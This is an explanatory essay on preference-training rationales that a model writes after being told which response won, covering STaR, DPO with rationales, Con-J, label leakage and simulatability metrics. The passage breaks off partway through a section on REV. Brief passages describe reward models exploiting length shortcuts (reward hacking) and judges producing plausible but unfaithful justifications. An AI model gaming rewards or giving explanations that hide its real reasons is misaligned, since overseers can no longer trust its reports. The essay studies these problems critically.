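# Explanations of preferences written by a model that already knows which response won

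## Three ways to obtain a reason for a preference

Developers improve language models partly by collecting comparisons. An annotator, often a person and sometimes another model, reads a prompt with two candidate responses and marks the better one. The prompt and its two responses make up a preference pair, and the annotator's mark is the preference label. The label records which response won but not why, so developers often ask a language model to write a reason, or rationale. They usually tell the model which response won before asking for the explanation, and a rationale written this way is a label-conditioned rationale. Developers train other models on these rationales, grade other models against them, and sometimes read them as a guide to what their own training signal rewards.

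Suppose a user asks, "How many moons does Mars have?" Response A reads "Two: Phobos and Deimos." Response B reads "Mars has three moons. They are small, dark and irregular in shape, and they orbit far closer to the planet than our Moon does to Earth. Asaph Hall discovered the largest, Phobos, in 1877." Response A is correct, but the annotator, hurrying through a long queue, assumes that the longer response is more careful and marks B as better without reading it through.

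Label noise, meaning labels that are mistaken or that other annotators would reverse, is common. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online participants judge pairs from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset. They agreed with the existing labels 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### How labels train a model

Most preference training starts from a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. A reward model, which developers train on preference labels to score responses, gives each response a number r. The formula turns two such numbers into the probability that an annotator prefers A to B:

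P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives about 73%, and a gap of two gives about 88%.

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers take a language model, add an output layer that produces a single number, and adjust the model until its scores predict the winners in the dataset with high probability. The scores then become the reward for training the policy, which is the model developers want to improve. The policy generates responses and learns to favor the ones that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method that drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and adjusts the policy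 itself to make winning responses more probable relative to losing ones.

Under either method the Mars label does damage. It pushes Response B up and Response A down, miscount included.

### What a label leaves out

The Mars label is compatible with preferring long answers, full sentences, answers with dates in them, or the number three, and nothing in the pair shows which lesson is right. *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with length. An annotator may favour a longer response in one case because it is comprehensive and a shorter one in the next because it is concise. The paper uses two datasets that differ in this respect. In UltraFeedback, winning responses average 1,305 characters and losing ones 1,124, while in Orca DPO Pairs the winners are shorter, averaging 784 characters against 978.

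A reward model can rely on response length when its labels contain little information about quality. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF with increasing shares of the labels swapped at random. The correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 with half of them swapped, which leaves no information about quality.

A single score also has to stand for several qualities at once. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness among the qualities that a reward model compresses into one number. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *RationalRewards*, a paper on image generation, that this compression discards the reasoning behind human judgments and lets generators exploit shortcuts. In their runs with a bare score, the reward kept rising while the pictures got visibly worse.

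Developers hope that a written reason will single out the intended lesson. Just and colleagues add rationales to the training loss for that purpose, and Mahan and colleagues train generative reward models, which write an analysis before giving a verdict. People sometimes write the reasons. HelpSteer3, the expert-annotated dataset behind *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), includes detailed human rationales with its labels. Wang and colleagues consider human rationales too expensive to collect at scale. Because labels are plentiful, a model usually writes the reasons, and its developers have to decide what information to give it before it starts.

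### The three orders of writing

Let x stand for the prompt and both responses, y for the label, and z for the rationale. A vertical bar means "given".

A model that writes a label-conditioned rationale draws z from q(z | x, y), so it sees both responses and which one won. Wang and colleagues, whose notation this is, call this hindsight, and their prompt supplies the label as a one-line hint about the human preference. Mahan and colleagues trace the idea to the Self-Taught Reasoner, a 2022 method for reasoning problems that gives a model the correct answer to a problem it has failed and has it reason backward to a justification.

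The model first writes a label-blind rationale, drawn from p(z | x), and then gives a verdict, drawn from p(y | x, z). Since the model never sees the label, its verdict often contradicts it. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on image pairs, the strongest judge, Gemini 3 Pro, matched the human labels on 72% to 81% of pairs, depending on the benchmark.

A judge can also choose a verdict before it gives a reason. It samples its own verdict ŷ from p(y | x), then samples a verdict-first explanation z from p(z | x, ŷ).

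Related fields use other names for these orders. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the label-blind order "explain-then-predict" and the verdict-first order "predict-then-explain". *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) calls them "rationale-first" and "answer-first", and implements them as two prompt templates that differ only in order, so that any difference in behaviour comes from the order.

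For the Mars pair, the three orders might yield these texts, all invented:

| Order | What the model has when it writes the reason | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Label-conditioned | The pair and the annotator's label, B | "Response B is better because it puts the answer in context. It describes the moons' shape and orbits and dates a discovery, while Response A offers only a bare count and two names." |
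| Label-blind | The pair alone | "The question calls for a number. Response A gives two, which is correct, and names both moons. Response B gives three, which is wrong, and the extra detail does not repair that. Response A is better." |
| Verdict-first | The pair and its own verdict, here B | "Response B. It is more informative and describes what the moons are like, while Response A is very brief." |

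The verdict-first judge happened to choose B. On another run it might choose A and defend that instead.

Few readers would be able to tell label-conditioned and verdict-first texts apart, and the formulas for z match as well, since both condition on a verdict. The difference is who reached the verdict. *Are Training Resources Insufficient?* (2021) describes predict-then-explain models as producing "label-conditioned" explanations, but the label there is the model's own prediction, whereas in a preference dataset somebody else made the decision. A verdict-first judge produced the verdict it defends, so its reason might reflect something of how the verdict arose. A model with the label in its prompt took no part in the annotator's choice and can only reconstruct the reasons for that choice from x and y.

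Label-blind writing has a different advantage, which is that the reason exists before the verdict and can influence it. But the reason may not have influenced it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that a coherent chain of reasoning may still justify an answer that other factors determined.

### Faithful to what?

A rationale is faithful when it identifies what actually produced the decision it explains. A plausible rationale can be unfaithful, because a convincing explanation can still miss the real cause. Preference rationales are harder to assess because there are several decisions they could explain. A rationale might be faithful to the annotator's reasons for the label, to the explaining model's own reading of the pair, or to the criteria a reward model applies after training on the labels.

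Most readers probably assume that a rationale gives the annotator's reasons. In the Mars case the annotator chose by length, so the praise for context is a wrong guess at the reason. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* describes a real case involving a request for short advertisements. The model o3-mini picked the same winner as the human annotators. Its stated reason was that this response marked its ads as under 100 characters, while the other never mentioned a character count. The human rationale gave four distinct reasons, and this was not among them.

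Annotators' own explanations are not a reliable standard either. In 200 of Wu's trials, the page asking participants to justify their choice showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their selection. Participants missed the swap in 91% of those trials. One participant, who had chosen an answer about the planet Venus, praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors. Some other justifications did reflect the original choice, so not all participants had lost track of their reasons. But even the person who made a choice can write a new justification for whatever response is on the screen instead of reporting their original reasons.

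Part of a preference may be impossible to put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared models trained directly on texts and preferences with models limited to criteria that a program can check or a sentence can state. By their estimate, words and programs can capture at least 85% of the shared preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. They claim only that the rival explanations they tested fail to account for the remainder, not that it is tacit knowledge. If they are right, even an ideal rationale for an annotator's choice between two short stories would be incomplete.

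The explaining model's own reading is the conclusion it would reach from x alone. A capable model without the label would pick Response A, so when the label leads it to defend B, its explanation conceals its own reading. A hint in the prompt can also change the reading itself. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) gave language-model judges two summaries written by the same language model, but labelled one as a language model's work and the other as the output of traditional machine learning. Compared with a blind condition, the labels moved between 0.29 (Qwen) and 0.51 (Gemma) of the judges' probability toward the verdict they favoured, and almost none the other way. Those labels named only a source, whereas a preference label names the winner, so a weaker effect would be surprising.

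A reward model's criteria are harder to see because they are in its weights and come from the whole dataset, not from any one annotator. Suppose the Mars label is one of thousands that tend to favor long responses. The trained reward model may then score Response B highly for its length, and a rationale about orbits and dates would not describe anything the model computes. The nearest evidence comes from another field. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) examined models trained on coupon and grocery data, and found that their rationales tended to give plausible explanations of decisions instead of the statistical regularities in the weights. Only 17% of the rationales on the coupon data, and 0.2% on the grocery data, mentioned a feature that the paper calls the anchor. These findings are correlational, and the models were not reward models, so the parallel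 is suggestive at best.

### True and still unfaithful

Every descriptive statement in the label-conditioned rationale about Mars is accurate. Response B does describe the moons' shape and orbits and date a discovery, and Response A does offer only a count and two names. But the rationale is unfaithful to all three preferences, because the annotator chose by length, the explaining model would have chosen A without the label, and the reward model (on the supposition above) also tracks length.

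True statements in favour of either response are easy to find. Mahan and colleagues give two judges' analyses of responses to a request to name two ocean animals. One response was "Dolphin and shark", and the other listed sharks, whales and dolphins. An untrained judge correctly noted that the longer list was more comprehensive. A judge that Mahan and colleagues had trained on preference data preferred the shorter one because, as it also correctly noted, the user wanted two species.

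A medical experiment suggests the same gap between truth and explanation. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a model people's health records, along with whether each person developed dementia within five years, and had it explain the outcome. A clinical expert rated a sample of the explanations highly for medical accuracy and for keeping to the record. But the risk factors in them may be common both among people who developed dementia and among the matched people who did not. Su and colleagues did not measure this directly, but offer it as one possible reason why models that learned to write such rationales before predicting did worse than models trained on labels alone. Rationales for preference pairs could have the same problem, because they have to account for a difference between two responses and can easily list merits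 that both share.

Some formal definitions of a good rationale do not require faithfulness. Wang and colleagues call a rationale explanatory if it holds enough information to predict y from x. In the analysis by Just and colleagues, a rationale is maximally informative when it always supports the labelled winner. When B is the labelled winner, the sentence "Response B is better" meets both standards without giving a reason for the preference.

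## How the label enters the prompt, and why developers put it there

### The hint in STaR

Preference researchers borrowed the hint from *STaR*, the Self-Taught Reasoner. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) wanted to improve a language model's reasoning without paying people to write thousands of worked solutions. They started with GPT-J, a publicly available model with 6 billion parameters. They also had about ten worked examples and a large set of questions with answers but no reasoning.

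Zelikman and colleagues' basic loop keeps the correct answers out of the prompt and uses them only to filter finished rationales. The model writes a rationale and an answer for every question. The researchers keep the rationales that end in the correct answer, fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on them, and repeat the process with the improved model. Mahan and colleagues describe this version in the background to their own work on judges. For preference pairs, the equivalent is to have a model compare the responses without seeing the label and keep the comparisons that agree with the annotator.

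The loop stalls because the model trains only on questions it already gets right. To fix this, Zelikman and colleagues mark the correct option in the prompt for each failed question and ask again, a step they call rationalization. One of their example prompts has the question "Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?", with the word CORRECT beside "grocery cart". In the example rationale, the answer should be a place for groceries before checkout, and a grocery cart makes the most sense. If the model's new rationale ends in the right answer, they remove the hint and add the question and rationale to the training set "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint".

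In the notation used above, the basic loop samples from p(z | x) and rationalization samples from p(z | x, y). Zelikman and colleagues suggest that the second distribution may be better to search. Sound arguments for a hard question may be very rare without the answer in the prompt and fairly common with it.

The hint helped in two of the three tests. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, GPT-J scored 60.0% after training to answer directly, 68.8% with the basic loop, and 72.5% when rationalization was added. Accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1% to 32% after a single round with hints. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, hints made little difference (10.7% with them, 10.1% without), and hinted rationales covered only 0.5% of the training questions.

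A preference pair is a harder setting for this method. In addition problems, a wrong step almost always produces a wrong total, so checking the total also checks the reasoning. A blind guess passes the filter one time in five on a five-option question, but one time in two on a preference pair. Zelikman and colleagues report that their method collects many poor rationales on binary decisions, and they leave the problem of filtering those out unsolved. Extra sampling does not solve it, because a judge that flips a coin eight times will match the label at least once in 255 cases out of 256. When Zelikman and colleagues tried more varied sampling in place of the hint, the model more often reached right answers through wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse than those from the basic loop.

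With the hint in the prompt, the filter checks even less, because the model can copy the answer. In some runs, Zelikman and colleagues left hints in part of the training data so that the model would not lose the ability to use them. The model apparently learned that the hinted option was always right. One question asked where Billy might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote that an airport is a place where people wait for flights, and that the answer is therefore the train station. This matched the dataset's answer, so the rationale would pass the filter.

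### Asking why the winner won

STaR gives the hint only for questions that the model has failed, whereas Just and colleagues reveal the winner of every pair. They take a public preference dataset, give an off-the-shelf language model the prompt and both responses, and ask it why the preferred response is preferred. One version of the request asks for a general rationale, which gives high-level reasons without detail. The other asks for a detailed rationale that is as specific as possible.

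Just and colleagues publish three pairs of sample rationales, all written by Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small open model. One pair concerns the hormones that the kidneys secrete. According to the general rationale, the winner "directly answers the question" while the loser "goes into excessive detail". According to the detailed rationale, the winner offers "a clear and detailed explanation" and names two hormones, while the loser mentions hormones "without specifying which hormones or their functions". The two rationales describe the same responses and cannot both be accurate, yet both support the labelled winner. Just and colleagues present the samples to show that each request produced the level of detail they intended, and do not discuss the conflict.

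To train on these texts, they start from the joint probability of the label and the rationale. They write r for the rationale, x for the prompt alone, y_w and y_l for the winning and losing responses, and ≻ for "is preferred to":

p(y_w ≻ y_l, r | x) = p(y_w ≻ y_l | x) · p(r | x, y_w ≻ y_l)

This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any two events, so the equation does not require the label to come first. The same joint probability equals p(r | x) · p(y_w ≻ y_l | x, r), which is the label-blind order. The advantage of Just and colleagues' version is practical. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) already supplies p(y_w ≻ y_l | x), so the rationale can come in as one extra factor. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

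loss = −E[ log σ( β·log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) + γ·log π(r | x, y_w ≻ y_l) ]

Here π is the policy in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of its starting point, and E is the average over the dataset. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Everything inside σ is ordinary DPO, and β scales the comparison with the frozen copy. The γ term is for imitation and rewards the policy for assigning high probability to the stored rationale when asked to "explain why the response y_w is preferred over the response y_l". Just and colleagues set γ to 2 in their main experiments, and setting it to 0 gives plain DPO.

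For the Mars pair, the rationale term trains the policy to write the sentence about context, orbits and dates when asked why B won. The loss neither checks that sentence nor requires the policy to reach a verdict from it. The finished policy writes no rationales when it answers users, so any benefit must come through the weights the two tasks share.

### What the 2024 experiments found

Just and colleagues used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and at most 12,000 training pairs per dataset. Each trained policy answered 512 held-out prompts, and GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general model, picked the better of two policies' answers to each prompt. The researchers shuffled the order of the answers and averaged three rounds of judging.

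The policies were compared with a supervised model trained only to imitate the winning responses. On the Orca pairs, plain DPO needed 9,000 pairs to level off at a win rate of about 60% against this model. The policy trained with rationales reached the same rate with 3,000 pairs and later passed 66%. Compared directly, the policy trained with rationales beat the DPO policy on both datasets, with win rates above 60% at the larger training sizes. The gains were smaller on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where exact matches rose from 34.9% to 35.7% for the Orca policies and from 31.5% to 33.1% for the UltraFeedback ones.

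The value of γ mattered little, as win rates against DPO for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 stayed between 55% and 62% when γ went from 1 to 10. The choice of model mattered more, since Zephyr-7B-Beta did no better than a draw with DPO when trained on detailed rationales. Rationales from other small models also worked, though a policy did slightly better with rationales from its own base model.

Policies learned faster from general rationales than from detailed ones. Just and colleagues think this is because general rationales repeatedly cite the same few qualities, such as clarity, conciseness and directness, which the policy can apply to new prompts. The three published samples of general rationales fit this explanation, as they all fault the losing response for including more than the prompt needed. Policies trained on the rationales also wrote much less than those trained with DPO, with average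 output length falling from 2,021 to 364 on Orca and from 2,066 to 1,299 on UltraFeedback.

This is decent evidence that a rationale can teach a model something the label does not. The winners in the Orca data are shorter than the losers on average, yet DPO, trained on the same labels, still produced a long-winded policy. But the difference in length complicates the win rates. The judging prompt asked GPT-4o which response was "more helpful, harmless, and concise", so some of the advantage may come from brevity. Just and colleagues also ran AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark that reports a length-adjusted win rate, and rationales still improved on DPO there, so brevity is probably not the whole explanation.

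They also trained on damaged rationales. In one run they shuffled the detailed rationales among the pairs, so that each discussed some other prompt, and the resulting policy won fewer than 1% of contests against the policy trained on the original rationales. In another they kept each general rationale with its own pair but negated its meaning, and that policy won 10%. The shuffled policy must be far worse than plain DPO, which loses to the policy trained on the original rationales by a much narrower margin. So the content of the rationales matters, and training on irrelevant ones is worse than training on none.

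Every policy in the experiments trained on explanations written for the labelled winner, on damaged copies of them, or on no explanations, so none of the experiments used label-blind rationales. A comparison with a model that wrote its reasons before seeing any verdict would show whether the label in the prompt added anything beyond a relevant discussion of the two responses. Without that comparison, the results support adding rationales but don't show whether the model writing them should know the winner. Just and colleagues also give an information-theoretic argument for rationales, which likewise assumes that the text tracks the label. A later version of the paper, Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment*, has a new title and a rewritten abstract that puts more weight on the ambiguity of bare labels.

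### Hints for both sides

Some training methods also need a model to argue for the losing response. In *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Con-J (short for contrastive judgments), a generative judge that writes its rationale before naming the better answer. They applied DPO to judgments instead of ordinary responses, so each training example needs a good judgment, which picks the labelled winner, and a bad one, which picks the loser or fails to choose.

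They first ask an untrained model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, to judge each pair eight times without a hint, and sort the results by the label. This often fails because the model may pick the same side all eight times, leaving nothing to contrast. So they also prompt it once with a true hint about which answer is better and once with a false one, to "compel the LLM to generate judgments that prefer specific answers". The training example pairs these two judgments with the original prompt, without the hint. An October 2024 preprint of the same work, *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, already included this step.

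Given the hint that Response B is better, a model might write the Mars rationale about orbits and dates, but given the opposite hint, it might write that A gives the correct count. Since the annotator marked B, the pipeline would use the accurate judgment as the bad example and train the judge away from it. Con-J also relies on the model arguing for either side on request, which makes it harder to treat a hinted rationale as evidence of what made the winner better.

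Ye and colleagues tested the judges on three collections of their own, covering text creation, school mathematics and code. Accuracy means agreement with the human label, in percent:

| Judge | Creation | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct, untrained | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Con-J, repeated sampling only | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Con-J, with hints as well | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Standard reward model on the same labels | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |
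| GPT-4o | 55.6 | 74.8 | 68.1 |

Without hints, Con-J performs worse than the standard reward model in all three domains. With hints it performs better, although only the lead in text creation is statistically significant. The comparison does not isolate the quality of the hinted reasons, because the hinted judge probably also learned from more of the data. Hints yield a contrasting pair for any prompt, while repeated sampling yields one only when the model's judgments vary between samples.

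When Ye and colleagues trained this judge only to reproduce good judgments, its accuracy in text creation was 54.6%, a point above the untrained model. They suggest that good judgments share stock patterns, and that a model trained only to imitate them learns the patterns but not when to apply them. For example, "Answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" and the same sentence with the answers swapped can both be correct, for different pairs. The rationale term used by Just and colleagues is also pure imitation, but it improved a policy's answers, not a judge's verdicts.

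Ye and colleagues then used GPT-4o to grade the mathematics rationales that Con-J wrote when judging without help, at six points in training. The rationales became more correct as training went on, but they agreed less and less often with the verdicts that followed them. In one example, the problem was to find how many metres a day soldiers must lay to finish a 2,000-metre line in two days, after laying 350 metres a day for three days. Con-J's rationale described the wrong answer (700) as "straightforward and accurate" and the right one (475) as also correct, and Con-J then chose the right one. Ye and colleagues suspect that the preference labels, which mark only the winner, train the verdict faster than the reasoning. When the rationale and verdict disagreed, accuracy was 59.9%, compared with 85.0% overall.

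Writing rationales did protect the judge against a bias that the researchers planted in the data. They took pairs of mathematics answers in which the preferred answer was correct and the other wrong, and made the preferred answers wordier in training. When every training pair carried this bias, a version of Con-J that gave only verdicts picked the right answer in 47.1% of the test cases where that answer was the shorter one, slightly worse than guessing. The version that also wrote rationales was right in 58.7% of them, which is still poor for a choice between two.

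### The developers' case for showing the label

Developers add the hint mainly because an unaided model often disagrees with the annotator, and a model that picks the wrong response will write a rationale for it. The untrained model in Ye and colleagues' table matched the label on 53.6% of text-creation pairs, barely better than chance. If it wrote one blind rationale for each of 1,000 such pairs, about 460 would favour the response the annotator rejected. Adding those texts to a training set would pair a label saying B won with an argument for A. Just and colleagues' reversed rationales, which won only 10% of their contests, suggest how much harm that mismatch might do.

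Filtering out the disagreements would avoid the mismatch, but nearly half of these pairs would lose their rationales. It would also remove the hard pairs in particular, since a weak judge gets those wrong. Zelikman and colleagues similarly argue that, for their questions, the hint brings in difficult problems that would otherwise never reach the training set. They add that the blind rationales that survive tend to come from questions where the model was already confident, so it has less to learn from them.

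The cost and quality of human-written explanations are also considerations. The human-written explanations for CommonsenseQA include the sentence "This word was most relevant" more than 150 times. When Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rank explanations, the workers were 74% more likely to prefer the model's version to the human one. Zelikman and colleagues read this as a sign of how hard it is to get good explanations from people, not as proof that the model writes like a skilled human. The model had trained without hints, so the result favours machine-written rationales in general but is not evidence about label-conditioned ones.

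The practice continued after 2024. Besides Con-J, a recent case is the one-line hint in Wang and colleagues' 2026 work, which they call preference-anchored rationalization. These few research papers don't establish how widespread the practice has become, since none of them surveys what other developers do. They also don't show whether the large commercial laboratories write their rationales this way.

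The case for the hint also rests on the assumption that when a model and an annotator disagree, the model is wrong. That is reasonable for arithmetic, and for the mathematics labels in Ye and colleagues' data, which a second annotator checked. It is weaker for text creation, where GPT-4o, a much stronger model than Qwen2-7B-Instruct, matched only 55.6% of the labels. GPT-4o may be a poor judge of poems and headlines, or the labels may record preferences that nobody could work out from the text alone, in which case a hinted model has to guess at the reasons. Sometimes the annotator has made a mistake. If a model judged the Mars pair without seeing the label and picked A, a pipeline built on STaR's logic would count that as a failure and prompt the model again with B marked as the answer.

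## When the rationale only repeats the verdict

If a pipeline prompts the model again with the winning response marked, it will eventually get an argument for that response. The argument may contain no reason, because a rationale can match the label perfectly by restating it. This is label leakage, in which the wording or stance of the rationale reveals the label, so a reader can tell which response won without learning why. The similarly named *Preference Leakage* (2025) is about a different problem, a judge's bias toward models that learned from its outputs.

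The crudest form of leakage is naming the winner. Five of the six sample rationales that Just and colleagues publish contain the word "preferred", in phrases such as "the first response is preferred". A reader could recover the label from such a phrase alone.

The sixth sample concerns a word problem about how much a man named James pays a show's cast per episode. The rationale goes through the winning response's arithmetic ($60,000 for the minor characters, $225,000 for the major ones, $285,000 in all) and calls the response clear and accurate, but never mentions the losing one. The general rationale for the same pair faults the losing response only for unnecessary detail, so that response probably reached $285,000 too, and the praise may not distinguish the two responses.

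Leakage can also appear as stock criteria. For example, "Response B is clearer and more helpful" would fit the winner of almost any pair, whatever the prompt.

Leakage alone does not make a rationale bad. A reader told that Response B miscounts the moons can infer that A won, but the miscount is still a real reason. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that human-written explanations give away the answer about 85% of the time for a set of commonsense questions and about 97% of the time for a set about whether one sentence implies another. They did not count this against the explanations. It is more useful to ask how much a rationale contains besides the verdict.

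Deleting phrases that mention the answer does not show that a rationale was written without it. *Minerva* (2026), which trains language models for cyber threat intelligence, has a model justify the correct labels on hard prompts and tells it not to "say or imply that the answer was provided". The model still sees the labels as it writes and ends with them, so its rationale may depend on them even if it never mentions them.

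### How a bare verdict gets full marks

Just and colleagues support the use of rationales with an information-theoretic analysis that does not separate reasons from verdicts. In their notation, which differs from the one above, S is the prompt with its two responses, Z is the label (1 if the first response won, 0 if the second did), and R is the rationale. For part of the analysis they reduce R to a single bit, which is 1 if the text supports the first response and 0 if it supports the second. A careful comparison and a one-line verdict that favor the same response therefore have the same R.

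Let β be the probability that the stance matches the label, and α the probability that it contradicts the label:

β = P(R=1 | Z=1, S) = P(R=0 | Z=0, S)
α = P(R=1 | Z=0, S) = P(R=0 | Z=1, S) = 1 − β

Just and colleagues then compute the conditional mutual information between label and rationale:

I(Z;R|S) = H(Z|S) − H(Z|S,R)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has none. The formula gives the uncertainty about the label that remains after reading the pair, minus what remains after reading the rationale too.

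Suppose 70% of annotators would prefer the first response, so P(Z=1|S) = 0.7. The uncertainty before reading any rationale is 0.881 bits. The calculation below uses β = 0.9.

- The rationale supports the first response with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. In that case the first response won with probability 0.63/0.66, or 95%, which leaves 0.267 bits of uncertainty.
- The rationale supports the second response with probability 0.34. In that case the first response won with probability 0.07/0.34, or 21%, which leaves 0.734 bits.
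- The average remaining uncertainty is 0.425 bits, so the rationale has supplied 0.881 − 0.425 = 0.456 bits.

Other values of β give:

| β, chance that the stance matches the label | Information supplied, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.88 |

Suppose the whole rationale is "The first response is better" whenever the first response won, and "The second response is better" whenever it lost. The stance always matches the label, so β is 1. The sentence supplies 0.88 bits, which is all the uncertainty about the label, so no rationale can score higher, whatever reasons it contains.

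A model that has the label in its prompt can bring β close to 1 without finding any reason for the preference, since it only has to follow the instruction. Developers who discard rationales that fail to support the label raise β further.

A label-blind rationale scores 0 bits because the model writes it from S alone, so for any given pair, the text is equally likely to favour the first response whichever one the annotator chose. Even a blind rationale that catches the miscounted moons gets 0 bits, while "Response B is better" gets the maximum when the model has seen the label. If annotators wrote the rationales, the extra bits could come from their actual reasons, but with a hinted model they can only come from the hint.

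Under the formula, a rationale that always argues for the loser (β = 0) also scores 0.88 bits, because a reader who knows the pattern can reverse it. Just and colleagues consider only β values of 0.5 and above. The maximum score depends on how contested the pair is. If 95% of annotators would agree, a rationale can supply at most 0.29 bits, whereas an even split allows a full bit. So a bare verdict scores highest on the pairs where annotators are most evenly split, and for some of those pairs there may be no good reason to prefer either response.

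Just and colleagues split P(Z=1|S) into a prediction f(S) from the pair and a correction ε for influences that the pair does not show. They conclude that rationales help most when a prediction from the pair alone is overconfident. But the formula uses only the sum of f(S) and ε, so if the sum is 0.7, a rationale gets the same score whether f(S) was exactly right or badly off.

### What the rest of the analysis implies

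Just and colleagues also bound the generalization error, which is the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. For a model that predicts labels with the help of rationales, and for one that predicts without them, the bounds are:

with rationales: √( (2σ²/n) · ( I(θ;Z) + δ + η₁ ) )
without rationales: √( (2σ²/n) · ( I(θ;Z) + I(θ;S|Z) ) )

Here n is the number of training pairs, σ describes how widely the loss varies, and θ is the trained weights. The constant η₁ caps H(R|Z), which measures how much the rationales still vary once the label is known, and δ caps the information the weights retain about the pairs beyond what the labels and rationales supply. Rationales lower the bound when δ + η₁ is smaller than I(θ;S|Z).

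A rationale that only states the verdict satisfies these conditions very well. The label fully determines the rationale, so H(R|Z) is zero. A model that copies the verdict from the rationale retains no information about the pairs, so δ can be zero too. The model would have a tiny generalization error but would be useless on a new pair without a rationale. The bound also does not directly explain why the policies in the paper's experiments improved, because it describes a model that reads rationales when it predicts, and those policies did not read them.

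Just and colleagues use the bound to explain why policies learned faster from general rationales than from detailed ones. Detailed rationales contain more information that does not help predict the label, which makes η₁ larger. Taken to its limit, this reasoning favours a rationale with no detail.

The proof models the data as a chain, S → Z → R, in which the pair leads to the label and the label leads to the rationale. If C stands for the annotator's actual reasons, which the model never sees, then I(C;R|S,Z) = 0, so the rationale adds no information about those reasons beyond the pair and the label.

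Read strictly, the chain implies the stronger claim that R depends on S only through Z. Every rationale for a winning first response would then come from the same distribution, whether the prompt was about kidneys or Mars. Stock praise fits this, but the detailed samples, which discuss particular hormones and salaries, do not. Just and colleagues probably do not intend the strict reading, since they say elsewhere in the appendix that the rationale depends on both the pair and the label. The strict reading does hold for the one-bit stance, because β is the same for every pair.

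None of this refutes their claims that informative rationales improve the prediction of preferences and reduce the number of pairs needed for training. They acknowledge that a rationale may not match its preference, and they do not claim that their rationales give an annotator's actual reasons for choosing a response.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Researchers who study explanations in question answering have tried to separate an explanation's content from its verdict. Hase and colleagues start with simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's output. Their observer is a small language model, T5-Base, that learns to predict another model's answer ŷ from the question x and the explanation ê. During training they randomly hide x or ê so that the observer learns to use both.

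At test time the observer predicts ŷ three times: from x and ê together, from x alone, and from ê alone. If the explanation alone is enough, the item goes into the leaking group, and otherwise into the non-leaking group. Within each group, Hase and colleagues calculate how much the explanation improves on the question:

gain = average of ( 1[ŷ | x, ê] − 1[ŷ | x] )
LAS = ½ · ( gain in the leaking group + gain in the non-leaking group )

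The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the observer predicts correctly and 0 when it does not.

One model in the study chose an answer and then explained it, so its explanations were verdict-first. On the sentence-implication task, they let the observer predict the answer 99.97% of the time, but their leakage-adjusted score was only 4.34 points, give or take about 4, compared with 4.31 for human explanations. On the commonsense questions, the observer correctly predicted the same kind of model's answers 92% of the time, but the leakage-adjusted score was −1.31, compared with 14.73 for human explanations.

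Hase and colleagues also had crowdworkers rate explanations on a five-point scale. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone revealed the answer, and the leakage-adjusted scores did not correlate well with the ratings. People who rate the quality of preference rationales may therefore be partly rewarding leakage.

Grouping the items still gives credit for leaking, however. Suppose each of 1,000 preference pairs has a rationale that only names the winner, and an observer gets 70% of them right from the pair alone. With the rationales it gets them all right, a gain of 30 points in the leaking group. The non-leaking group is empty, so calculating the overall score involves dividing by zero. Now suppose 30 of the rationales name the wrong response by mistake and the observer follows them. If it would have got 70% of those pairs right without the rationales, the gain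 in the non-leaking group is −70 points. The overall score is then −20, because those 30 pairs count as much as the other 970.

The observer is also an imperfect substitute for a human judge. When three of the researchers did the same task on 600 items, their judgments about which explanations leaked correlated with the observer's at 0.53, but the item-level scores correlated at only 0.29.

### REV

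Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each rationale with a deliberately empty one. They build the empty rationale, b, by merging the question and answer into a statement. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", b is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They then fine-tune two copies of a language model to predict the answer y, one from b alone (g′) and the other from b together with the rationale r (g):

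REV(x, y, r) = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

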